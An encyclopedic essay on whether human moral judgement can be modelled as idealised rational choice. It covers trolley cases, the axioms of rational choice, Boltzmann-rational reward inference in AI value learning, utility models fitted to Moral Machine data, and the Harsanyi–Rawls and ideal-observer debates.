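# Whether human moral judgement can be modelled as idealised rational choice

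## The question and the terms it needs

Moral judgement means reaching a verdict that an act, a policy or a person is right, wrong, permitted, required or blameworthy. Rational choice theory is the standard model of decision in economics, and researchers in law, sociology, cognitive science and machine learning have borrowed it. In this model, a person ranks the available options and chooses the highest, perhaps with some mistakes. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether moral verdicts fit the model. Discussion usually begins with a pair of cases about a runaway trolley.

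The British philosopher Philippa Foot invented the original trolley case, about a driver whose brakes fail. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the switch and footbridge cases their familiar form, and her paper *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) put the choice to a passer-by. In the switch case, the trolley is heading for five workmen, and the passer-by can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. In the footbridge case, the passer-by stands above the track next to a very large man and can save the five only by shoving him over the railing into the trolley's path, which will kill him.

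In both cases the choice is between one death and five. Yet people tend to judge that throwing the switch is acceptable and that pushing the man is wrong, as Bartels (2008) notes, and a columnist in the New Statesman (2025) described majority opinion in the same way. Everyone Thomson asked about the footbridge case told her that one may not push. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, found more support for the switch than for the push in every country they covered, though their online volunteers were far from unanimous against pushing. The evidence for a gap between the cases is therefore stronger than the evidence that a majority everywhere rejects the push.

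One explanation is the rational-plus-error view, on which people have a consistent underlying moral ranking and any departures from it are noise or bias. Here, people would rank one death as better than five, but something about the footbridge would make their verdict depart from that ranking. If the two cases really do rank equally, one of the two verdicts is a mistake, but it could be the verdict on the switch. The inventor of the footbridge case later came to deny that the bystander may turn the trolley.

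The other explanation, the separate-structure view, is that people never had such a ranking: rules, constraints, agreements or plural values produce moral judgement, and no single ranking of outcomes captures them. A constraint is a moral prohibition that holds even when breaking it would prevent more breaches of the same kind. For example, someone who accepts a constraint against killing will refuse to kill one person even to stop five other killings. If people judge in this way, a bias is not needed to explain their verdict on the footbridge, because they are judging shoving a man to his death and turning a trolley as different acts.

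### Preference, choice and moral judgement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as considering it more desirable or more choice-worthy. Economists have often used "preference" simply for whatever a person picks or would pick. But a person's choice can differ from her preference in the first sense. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, gives the example of a customer in a large wine shop who almost certainly does not buy her favourite bottle in the shop, because she has not looked at every shelf.

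A moral judgement is different from both a wish and an act. Someone may judge that the bystander ought to throw the switch, hope never to be that bystander, and freeze if she were. She could do all three without being insincere.

Verdicts also differ from preferences in form, because they sort options into the permitted, the forbidden and the required rather than ranking them. Thomson observed that people who agree that the driver may turn the trolley disagree about whether he must. She also thought that knowing which of two acts is worse does not by itself settle which of them is permissible. Inferring a ranking from moral verdicts therefore requires a further assumption, such as that the right act is always the highest-ranked one. But that assumption rules out acts that are permissible but second best, and ordinary morality seems to include many of them.

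A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options that the person ranks higher. The numbers need not measure happiness or self-interest, although "utility" once meant pleasure. A person who ranks options purely by how many strangers each would save also has a utility function. So far, only the order of the numbers matters, so scoring three policies 1, 2 and 300 records the same ranking as scoring them 1, 2 and 3.

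### Three conditions on a ranking

Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. An official's ranking is incomplete if, for example, the official has no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty.

Transitivity is the condition that someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. If breaking a promise is worse than telling a fib, and telling a fib is worse than turning up late, then breaking the promise is worse than turning up late.

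Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the condition that adding or changing a third option does not reverse the ranking of the first two. If a guest chooses an apple over nothing when the bowl also holds an orange, they should still choose the apple when the orange is gone.

All of these look harmless, but people have attacked each one. Whether completeness holds depends heavily on what "preference" means. If preference is just choice, completeness holds automatically, because a person at the switch does something even if she only stands there, but if preference is a judgement, she may have none. A record of her behaviour can therefore look complete even where she has no moral opinion. Many philosophers hold that rationality governs the judgements people actually make, without requiring them to have one about every pair of options.

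The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. Starting with A, she trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She has her original stamp back but has lost thirty cents, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that there is always some sum she would pay for an option she prefers, which is easier to grant for stamps than for moral wrongs.

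Suppose a polite guest leaves the apple in the fruit bowl because it is the last piece of fruit, but would have taken it if there had been an orange beside it. Her choices violate the condition, yet hardly anyone would call her confused. A defender of the condition can reply that "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple" are different options, so the inconsistency disappears once the options are properly described. The reply is a good one, but if an observer may redescribe the options whenever a pattern of choices looks inconsistent, no pattern can violate the condition, and consistency is no longer a standard that a person could fail to meet. A defender can make the same reply about the footbridge by counting "killing by pushing" and "killing by diverting" as different outcomes.

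### From a consistent ranking to maximisation

If a person's ranking of a finite list of options is complete and transitive, each option can be scored by the number of options on the list, including itself, that she ranks no higher than it. When she ranks one option above another, transitivity ensures that every option counted in the lower one's score is also counted in the higher one's. The higher option is also counted in its own score but not in the lower one's, so it scores at least one point more. Options that she ranks level get equal scores. These scores are therefore a utility function, and picking the highest-ranked option is the same as picking the option with the most utility.

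The converse also holds. Any two numbers can be compared, and their order has no cycles, so no utility function of this kind can match a ranking that leaves a pair of options unranked or contains a cycle. On a finite list, then, a ranking has a matching utility function exactly when it is complete and transitive.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives matters when an observer has to infer a ranking from choices. Dean sets out the standard result for an observer who can see what a person would pick from every possible menu. A complete and transitive ranking explains those picks if and only if they meet two conditions. First, removing options the person did not pick must not change their picks, which is a version of the fruit-bowl condition. Second, if two options tie for best on a short menu, adding more options must leave either both or neither among the best. Nobody sees every menu, so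 economists use the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) to test whether a partial record of choices could come from maximising one well-behaved utility function.

The ranking so far gives only the order of the options, not how much better one is than another. To measure that difference, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used gambles. Someone might like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and be indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. Her ranking of lotteries then follows expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

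That requires two more axioms. Under independence (a separate condition from the fruit-bowl one), mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries, with the same probability, does not change how a person ranks them. Under continuity, no outcome is so bad that a person would refuse every gamble between it and something better than what she has, however small the chance of the bad outcome. People often say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars, but they accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Someone who sincerely thinks nothing could justify any risk of killing an innocent person does violate continuity, and it is much less obvious that she is mistaken.

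### Three claims inside one question

That derivation is a formal result and doesn't describe anyone's mental processes. The question whether one can model moral judgement as idealised rational choice usually covers much more.

The representation claim is that a person's judgements are those that maximising some utility function would yield. The mechanism claim is that her mind reaches those judgements by maximising, which means that it estimates how good each option is, compares the estimates and approves the best. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) makes this distinction for decision theory in general, between those who take utilities to be psychologically real and those who think they merely represent preferences.

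Idealisation means replacing a person's actual judgement with the one she would make on reflection if she were calm, fully informed, consistent and free of errors in reasoning. The authority claim is that whatever this idealised maximiser concluded would be what the person really values, and that her actual judgements are at best evidence of it.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. A clerk might rank acts by a short rulebook in which any act involving a lie is worse than any act without one, and otherwise the more helpful act is better. If the list of acts is finite and their order of helpfulness is settled, her verdicts form a complete and transitive order, so the representation claim is true of her. But she applies the rule without weighing a lie against the good it would do. Her consistency also gives an idealised maximiser no authority over her, and she might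 regard reflection that led her to abandon the rulebook as a kind of corruption.

Suppose a man weighs harms every time, but his weights shift depending on whether someone describes a policy by the lives it saves or the lives it loses. He maximises on each occasion, but no single function over the policies fits his record. If he learned that he was mostly maximising the comfort of people like himself, he might be ashamed, and would hardly accept even a tidied-up version of that function as the authority on his values. A magistrate whose rulings follow habit and contradict one another from week to week is the opposite case. The representation and mechanism claims both fail for her, but she could still sincerely say that the rulings she would give after full and consistent reflection are the ones that express what she cares about.

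A defender of the rational-plus-error view needs the authority claim. She needs the representation claim only for corrected judgements, since she already grants that actual judgements contain errors, and she does not need the mechanism claim. Some researchers sympathetic to the utility model make the mechanism claim anyway. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) propose that a moral theory is a set of weights that fix how much other people's welfare counts in a person's own utility function. They also propose that children infer these weights from a few noisy examples of what adults do. They offer this hypothesis about minds as an account of one part of morality.

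Defenders of the separate-structure view deny the mechanism claim. They also deny the representation claim if outcomes include only who lives and who dies. They have less reason to object to a ranking whose outcomes also include how each death came about, since this is the same move as in the last-apple example. The two sides would still disagree about authority, that is, whether a wiser version of the person who refuses to push would see the refusal as a mistake or would also refuse.

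People who build systems that learn values from human behaviour take a position on this question, even if they don't mean to. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the main techniques assume a utility or reward function describes human preferences well. These techniques include inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's evaluations of its output. They usually allow for mistakes through Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often but not always. If such a system observes people who throw the switch but refuse to push, and its designers have let utility depend only on the number of deaths, it can only treat the refusals as errors. An assistant that acted on the corrected values would push the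 man. If the designers instead count every refusal as a value, the system will preserve people's squeamishness and confusion along with their principles.

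## Modelling a person as a rational agent who makes errors

To model a person, the rational-plus-error view needs a utility function and an error model, which describes how her behaviour departs from maximising her utility. In reward inference, an observer assumes an error model, watches what the person does, and looks for the utility function that would have made that behaviour most likely. The conclusions depend as much on the assumed error model as on the observed behaviour.

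### Boltzmann rationality

The standard error model is Boltzmann rationality. If a person values option a at U(a), the probability that she chooses it is

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b)),

where the sum runs over every option b open to her, including a itself. The number β fixes how reliably she picks better options. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to choosing the best option every time. Suppose one of two options is better by 1 unit. She chooses it 52% of the time if β is 0.1, 73% if β is 1 and 95% if β is 3. Mistakes also become rarer as they become more costly. With β at 1, she would reach the same 95% if the options were 3 units apart.

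Dividing P(a) by P(b) cancels the sum, and taking the natural logarithm leaves

log(P(a)/P(b)) = β(U(a) − U(b)).

The left-hand side is all an observer can estimate from choices between a and b, so she learns only the product of β and the difference in utility. Adding ten to every utility leaves this product unchanged, and so does doubling every utility while halving β. Someone who cares a great deal but judges erratically can therefore show the same pattern of choices as someone who cares half as much and judges more steadily. Researchers often set β to 1, which amounts to choosing a unit for utility.

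Inverse reinforcement learning began in 2000 with methods that looked for a reward function under which an expert's behaviour beat every alternative by a clear margin, but real experts are inconsistent and sometimes do badly. Between 2007 and 2010, probabilistic methods built on the Boltzmann formula took over. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists had been using the same formula since the 1970s but interpreted it differently. The economists assume that a person always picks the option she values most, but that the observer cannot see everything she cares about. A commuter who usually drives, but takes the bus when her knee hurts, looks erratic to anyone who doesn't know about the knee. If these hidden considerations follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, the observer sees exactly the Boltzmann frequencies. An influential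 machine-learning method from 2007 instead treats the same variation as a failure to optimise.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses a third derivation, which starts from someone who settles for choices that are, on average, within some margin of the best. The Boltzmann formula is then the least specific description of her behaviour that is consistent with that margin.

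The Boltzmann formula can fit a person who makes many mistakes or one who makes none, so a good fit to someone's moral verdicts does not show whether any of them was wrong. The formula is also an odd description of a person with limited time and knowledge because, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know exactly how much every option is worth.

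### A judge who is reluctant to do harm

Suppose someone judges many dilemmas in which she could save five people by killing one. She values saving the five 1 unit more than sparing the one, but her reluctance to do harm herself counts against acting by 2 units. Acting therefore scores 1 − 2 = −1 compared with standing by. With β at 1, the probability that she endorses acting is 1/(1 + e), or 27%.

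Three learners are given the same hundred verdicts, 27 for acting and 73 against, and all three assume that β is 1. The logarithm of 27/73 is about −1, so they infer the same overall gap between the options, but they divide it into different components.

| Learner | Treatment of the reluctance | Inferred utility of acting, compared with standing by | Advice to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | No term for it | −1 | Stand by |
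| Reluctance as bias | Subtracts it from her values | +1 | Act |
| Reluctance as value | Keeps it among her values | −1 | Stand by |

The second learner must also estimate the size of the reluctance, which it can do from further cases. Suppose the judge also considers a rescue boat that can reach either five drowning people or one, and sending it to the five involves no harmful act. Without the reluctance, she endorses saving the five 73% of the time. The fall to 27% when the reluctance applies corresponds to a reluctance of 2 units.

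If the noise-only learner describes cases only by the numbers of lives, it predicts 27% for the boat case too, which is badly wrong. The other two learners both predict 73%. They make the same predictions about every verdict the judge will ever give on cases like these, but they give her opposite advice.

### Errors with a pattern

Whenever β is above zero, the modelled person chooses the better of two options more often than the worse one. A learner that allows only for noise therefore cannot infer that someone usually gets a choice wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a man who smokes every day but regrets it and wants to quit. A noise-only learner could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

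They kept the Boltzmann formula and added two more sources of error. An agent could have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. It could also discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so the agent prefers $100 today. But it also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and it switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

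Evans and colleagues put such agents on a small street map with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. A naive agent sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and gives in. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes a longer route. The learner compares many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise, and gives more weight to those that make the observed walks likely.

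In the most telling test, the agent ate donuts twice and reached the café once, by the long route. A learner without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café trip as noise. The fuller model, which included such discounting, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% agreed, but the margin of error was seven percentage points, so an even split can't be ruled out. The test does show that a structured error model can reverse the conclusion that noise alone would give. But the researchers judged the model against other people's guesses about the agent, and they decided themselves that impatience was a bias and not part of what the agent wanted.

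Later work has modelled other limits in more detail. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, describe agents that plan well but rely on decaying memories, as when someone looks for a phone in places where it cannot be. In a simulated maze, their learner recovered an agent's rate of forgetting from fewer than 100 steps, but they had given it the correct form of the memory model in advance, which nobody can do for a real person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that behaviour alone is generally not enough to identify the best policy for an agent that discounts hyperbolically.

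A simpler approach is to keep the noise model and adjust β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that a noise model could approximate many systematic biases if the learner estimated β from data instead of assuming it. But this doesn't solve the case of the smoker, because however low β is, the habit he regrets still looks like the option he prefers.

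Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, went further and gave each human comparison its own β, where reinforcement learning from human feedback still usually uses a fixed one. They used a language model to estimate how likely it was that a cognitive bias had led to the person's preference, and lowered β as that likelihood rose. The learner treats a comparison with β near zero as close to a coin toss, so it learns almost nothing from it.

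The method was tested on questions designed to trigger known biases, with simulated training labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with β fixed at 1 answered correctly only 1.8% of the time. With adjusted values of β, it answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the same model before this training. A learner can therefore be far more accurate than the labels it learns from, but it needs a detector that recognises the bias. For the four kinds of bias on which the detector was little better than chance, the gain was at most one percentage point.

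The questions in that test also had right answers. One of the biases was the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be true. We have no comparable answer key for the reluctant judge's verdicts. A detector that flagged every refusal to do harm would discount her 73 refusals and infer from the other 27 verdicts that she favours acting. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where a long record of experiments shows that people choose less rationally.

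### Utility models of moral judgement

Researchers have fitted models of this kind to moral decisions as well. In the theory of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, the utility of a person i is

U = (1 − γ)Rᵢ + γ Σ αⱼRⱼ,

where Rᵢ is her own welfare, Rⱼ is the welfare of another person j, γ measures how much she cares about others in general, and αⱼ measures how much she cares about j. Suppose γ is 0.2, and she gives her brother a weight of 1 and her neighbour a weight of 0.5. She will then give up one unit of her own welfare if her brother gains more than four units or her neighbour more than eight. The Boltzmann formula turns these utilities into choices.

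Weights on particular people would help little with strangers, so the theory derives them from weights on relationships, such as being kin, belonging to the same group or having exchanged favours. A child who sees that her aunt favours relatives can predict how the aunt will treat a cousin the child has never met. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated society of 20 agents. A learner saw up to 2,000 decisions, mostly made by its own relatives and group members. The learner soon worked out their weights but remained unsure about outsiders. Because the agents were built to follow the theory, the simulation shows that a learner could acquire such weights, but it isn't evidence that real children do.

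Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) estimated such weights for real people in *Inferring Hidden Motives*. They had participants choose repeatedly between two ways of dividing payoffs with another player, and compared 526 possible utility functions. Most people gave a stranger's payoff some positive weight but gave their own about nine times as much. Participants also predicted one another's choices, and a model that updated graded beliefs about the other player's weights matched those predictions better than models that sorted players into types.

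However, these are facts about choices, and someone who keeps the larger share may well think she ought to give it away. The experiment was also deliberately limited to preferences about who ends up with what, so it could not measure a reluctance to do harm oneself.

The Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars, comes closer to moral judgement. Visitors choose whether a car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes the site's twenty kinds of character by abstract features, such as being young, female, a doctor or an animal. In its model, each respondent gives every feature a weight, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the weights. The Boltzmann formula converts the difference in value between the two outcomes into a probability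 of swerving. The weights of respondents from one country are modelled as varying around a common average, so the answers of other Danes help to predict those of a new Danish visitor.

Kim and colleagues drew samples of up to 128 people from a pool of 10,000 respondents, fitted the model to eight of each person's answers and used it to predict the other five. Accuracy rose as the samples grew, but not for a version that treated each person in isolation. In a separate sample of 1,727 Americans, people took longer over dilemmas where the model predicted near-even odds. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the model describes how people resolve dilemmas. The evidence is weak, because any model that identifies the hard cases, including one in which two rules conflict, would predict slower answers to them.

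Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions. Adding up the value of the characters on each side predicted 71.9% of the decisions. A model with only two rules, a penalty for swerving and another for pedestrians who cross illegally, predicted 63.0%, and combining the two models raised accuracy to 75.6%. A neural network without these built-in assumptions predicted 76.8%. Always choosing the majority answer to each dilemma would have predicted only 80.4%, because people disagree.

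The penalty for swerving represents the judge's reluctance to swerve. Agrawal and colleagues put it in the value function, as a moral principle. They could have put the same number in the error model without changing any predictions, so the model's accuracy is no reason to treat the reluctance as a principle rather than an error, or the reverse.

The researchers closed the gap with the neural network by finding dilemmas on which the two models disagreed and adding principles until the simpler model also reached 76.8%. Some of these principles don't fit easily with the idea of summing values. Suppose a car must hit either a girl or an old woman, and then add another woman to each side. In a sum, the two extra women cancel out. But when the girl's side was crossing illegally, people were less willing to spare it if an adult was crossing with her, apparently because they excuse a child for breaking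 the rules and blame an adult. A follow-up experiment found the effect in three of the four comparisons where the researchers expected it. A utility function can account for this with one more term, but that term describes a rule about responsibility, which is the kind of rule defenders of the separate-structure view expect to find.

Another addition to the model looks more like a prejudice. The model needed a principle that favours humans over animals, and then an exception for criminals. When participants in a new experiment chose whether a person or a dog would be hit, they saved criminals between 11% and 28% less often than they saved other people. An accurate utility function will include this attitude whether or not people would stand by it on reflection.

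### The case for the model

The best argument for this approach from these studies is that it needs few parameters. The combined model of Agrawal and colleagues had 22 and the neural network had more than 3,000, yet their accuracy differed by about one percentage point. Anyone can read the 22 numbers and dispute them. The model is only relatively simple, since the researchers had to keep adding terms to gain the last percentage point, but a short list of weights accounted for most of its accuracy.

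A model of what people value can also apply to situations in which nobody has observed their behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily that nobody could observe how Danes behave under a low tax. Economists estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax, used them to predict the effects of other taxes, and concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most people better off. In robotics, researchers trained one simulated four-legged robot to imitate expert movement and another to pursue a reward inferred from it. When they disabled two of the legs, the imitator failed completely, while the other learned to crawl. Similarly, a model that assigns weights to moral considerations would still give an answer to a new dilemma that no past verdict covers.

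Finally, a system that uses the model can give people better advice than their own behaviour would suggest. A system that only imitated the smoker would hand him a cigarette, whereas one that separated his values from his impatience could help him quit. He would probably be grateful, because he already sees his smoking as a failure. The reluctant judge may not see her refusals that way. Telling her to act is good advice only if she would come to see her reluctance as the smoker sees his habit, and neither her verdicts nor the fitted model can show whether she would.

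## Moral judgement as the choice of an ideal chooser

Whether the reluctant judge is making a mistake might depend on what she would conclude under better conditions. Some philosophers and economists go further and hold that a correct moral judgement is whatever a suitably improved chooser would choose. They disagree about how to improve the chooser. One tradition takes away the chooser's knowledge of who she is, so that she cannot favour herself, while another gives her more knowledge than any real person has.

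### Harsanyi's impartial observer

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's moral preferences from their personal ones. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he gives the example of a rich man who favours capitalism because he would be a minor official under socialism. This is a personal preference. The man would be making a moral judgement if he chose between the two systems without knowing his own place in either.

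The argument has four premises:

1. A moral judgement about social arrangements is a preference that a person forms while disregarding her own position in them.
2. To disregard it, she supposes that she is equally likely to be anyone. In a society of n people, she has a 1/n chance of being each of them.
3. She can estimate how well off she would be in each person's place, with that person's tastes as well as their income and health.
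4. She chooses between the arrangements by expected utility.

Her expected utility under any arrangement is then

(1/n)U₁ + (1/n)U₂ + … + (1/n)Uₙ,

which is the average utility of the people in it. She therefore always prefers the arrangement with the higher average. Harsanyi reaches a form of utilitarianism this way without assuming at the start that anyone ought to maximise utility.

Suppose policy A gives one person a utility of 10 and another a utility of 2, while policy B gives each of them 5. With an equal chance of being either person, Harsanyi's observer has an expected utility of 6 under A and 5 under B, so she picks A. If the numbers were instead incomes in thousands of pounds, and each person's utility were the natural logarithm of income, her expected utility would be about 1.50 under A and 1.61 under B, so she would pick B. She can therefore be quite egalitarian about money,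 but she doesn't mind inequality in utility itself.

The third premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because someone judging whether a menu full of fish is fair to the students in a dormitory must go by how much the students like fish, not by how much she does. Harsanyi thought that comparing different people's preferences has a definite meaning because the same psychological laws govern them all, so if she had another person's biology and life history, she would have that person's tastes too. In practice she can only guess at other people's preferences, but he pointed out that people make such guesses whenever they decide which friend needs their time more.

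The fourth premise introduces utilities measured by gambles. The American philosopher John Rawls objected that these express a person's attitude to risk, which has no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that they show how much things matter to people. A man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must care at least a thousand times as much about the $1,000 as about the $5. Harsanyi was assuming that only the importance of the prizes affects the man's choice. But two students could care equally about going to university and still accept different risks to get there, because one of them dreads uncertainty. Their gambles would then give them different utilities, and the observer would give more weight to one student's education.

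### Rawls's original position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people who must agree on the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". In this "original position", they don't know their class, their talents or what they want from life. Harsanyi had used much the same device in the 1950s, but Rawls's parties choose differently. They follow the maximin rule, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is best. If the worst outcome is 2 under policy A and 5 under policy B, they pick B. Applied to institutions, the rule leads to the difference principle, which assesses economic arrangements by how well the worst-off people do.

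Rawls gave several reasons for such caution. The parties have no evidence from which to estimate their chances of ending up in any position. They care much more about securing a decent minimum than about gains above it, and some rival principles could leave them with lives they could hardly accept. They also choose only once, on behalf of their descendants, to whom they must be able to justify the choice. These reasons rested on the Kantian idea that sacrificing one person's interests for another's larger gain treats the first person merely as a means.

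Harsanyi thought the maximin rule was absurd. Someone offered a dull job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago would have to turn down Chicago, however safe the flight, because the plane might crash. By the same reasoning, she could never cross a street. He also imagined a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with it. The difference principle favours the second patient because he is worse off, but Harsanyi thought it was common sense to treat the first.

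Harsanyi also denied that the parties can avoid probabilities. Anyone who chooses a free bet on a candidate's victory over an equal bet on the candidate's defeat is acting as if victory is at least as likely as defeat. Similarly, preferring B to A means treating the chance of being the worse-off person as at least 5/8. If policy A gave the two people 1,000 and 4, maximin would still favour B, but the chance would have to be about 99.9%. Harsanyi saw no possible justification for assuming so high a chance. On the appeal to Kant, Harsanyi replied that giving a scarce drug to someone else does not use the patient who goes without.

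Rawls answered in 1974 that maximin was meant for the basic structure of society, not for doctors and their patients. Harsanyi called this a "singularly inept defense", since a health service faces the same choice for hundreds of thousands of patients at once. He was right that the size of the case makes no difference. But his examples count only against giving the worst-off absolute priority, and someone can reject that and still give them extra weight. A rule that counts the worse-off person's utility twice scores policy A at 14 and policy B at 15, so it favours B, as maximin does. If the better-off person got 12 instead of 10 under A, this rule would favour A, while maximin would still favour B. Richard Arneson, in *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism*, describes the result as a standoff. He finds the argument for maximin unconvincing, but he also thinks the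 sum of utilities is only one of many functions that morality might require us to maximise.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that this seemingly technical dispute about decisions under uncertainty comes from different moral ideals, and that Rawls left probabilities out to model autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality. Harsanyi partly concedes this, noting that the equal chances can be read as the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. On that reading the argument no longer derives morality from rationality alone, because its second premise is itself a moral one.

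### What the veil does to a constraint

Behind Harsanyi's veil, an observer with an equal chance of being any of the six people in the footbridge case clearly favours pushing, since they survive with probability 5/6 if the bystander pushes and 1/6 if he doesn't. A defender of constraints could reply that being shoved to one's death is worse than being hit by a trolley. Let survival be worth 1, death by trolley 0, and death by shoving −d. Pushing is then worth (5 − d)/6 and standing by is worth 1/6, so the observer wants the bystander to stand by only if d is more than 4. The shove would have to add more than four times the badness of the trolley death itself. Hardly anyone believes that, and people who refuse to push are not usually basing their judgement on how bad it would be to be the victim.

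People who accept a constraint against killing may still be perfectly impartial. A woman who accepts one could oppose pushing whoever is on the bridge, even if she were one of the five who would be saved. She has disregarded her own position, as the first premise requires. But she is still asking what the bystander may do, rather than which act she would bet on as a potential victim. Harsanyi's argument gives her no reason to change the question unless she already accepts that moral judgement is a matter of how well people fare.

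Harsanyi's theory leaves more room for ordinary morality than this suggests. He agreed with Rawls that classical utilitarianism wrongly makes every heroic sacrifice a duty, so he had the observer choose a moral code instead of a single act. Most people would rather live under a relaxed code than under one that required their best at every moment, so the relaxed code could have the higher average utility even if society became somewhat poorer. The observer might also choose a code that forbids pushing people off bridges, if people value that security enough. The prohibition would then depend on how much people value the security, whereas the woman who refuses to push thinks it holds regardless.

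### Choosers who know more

In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, imagines all of them vividly, has no personal stake or attachments, and is consistent and otherwise normal. As Kawall notes, Richard Brandt held such a view in his early work, and the "archangel" in R. M. Hare's moral theory is a similar figure.

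Firth's observer doesn't have to choose without knowing who she will be, so she can disapprove of the push. But two observers who know everything and want nothing for themselves might still react to it differently, and the theory gives no way to tell which of them is right.

Full-information accounts idealise the person herself. Brandt later held that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton defined a person's good as what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. Michael Smith applied the idea to reasons for action, including moral ones. He argued that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, and he expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires. Economists who try to "purify" preferences rely on a similar idea, as do AI researchers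 who have proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as a goal for machines.

Harsanyi's observer needs some account of idealised preferences, because an average of utilities is only as good as the preferences it is based on. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. A policy that helped her marry him would satisfy her actual preference but make her miserable.

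Sobel had himself argued against full-information accounts in 1994, and Connie Rosati did so the following year. To rank the lives open to her, the ideal self has to know what each would be like from the inside. But some experiences make others impossible. In Sobel's example, a person who has experienced several possible first kisses can no longer find out what another would be like for someone who has never kissed anyone. The same goes for a life of settled religious faith and a life of doubt, if each depends on not having lived the other. One proposed fix lets the ideal self live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. But she would still have to compare the lives as someone who remembers dozens of them, and a sheltered life may look quaint or suffocating to her just because she remembers the others.

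Rosati worried that such a person might be a stranger. So much information could change her character, and it isn't obvious why the actual woman should defer to what this altered version of herself cares about. Railton's account partly answers this worry in advance, since the ideal self is an adviser who says what the actual woman should want in her actual circumstances. Sobel adds that people often defer to better-informed strangers without finding it alienating, as when they ask locals where to eat. The comparison is persuasive for restaurants because the visitor learns only how to satisfy the tastes she already has. It is weaker if the information would change her tastes, and weaker still if it would change her principles.

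David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should idealise those desires. We charge a watch's battery so that the watch shows the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If it did, there would be no reason to charge the battery. Similarly, improving a person's judgement makes sense if she is trying to detect a value that exists independently, but then her improved response doesn't create that value. Enoch thought that defenders of ideal-response theories start from actual desires, see that these give the wrong answers, and add idealisation as a patch.

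Sobel replies that there is an independent fact to get right, but it is a fact about the options. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best may rinse her mouth between flavours to learn how each one really tastes, and nobody needs to know the right answer beforehand. Likewise, the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants a marriage that isn't available. Information lets her respond to the real option instead of the imagined one, and her response is still her own. Enoch published a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel's reply explains why a theory based on desires would require accurate information.

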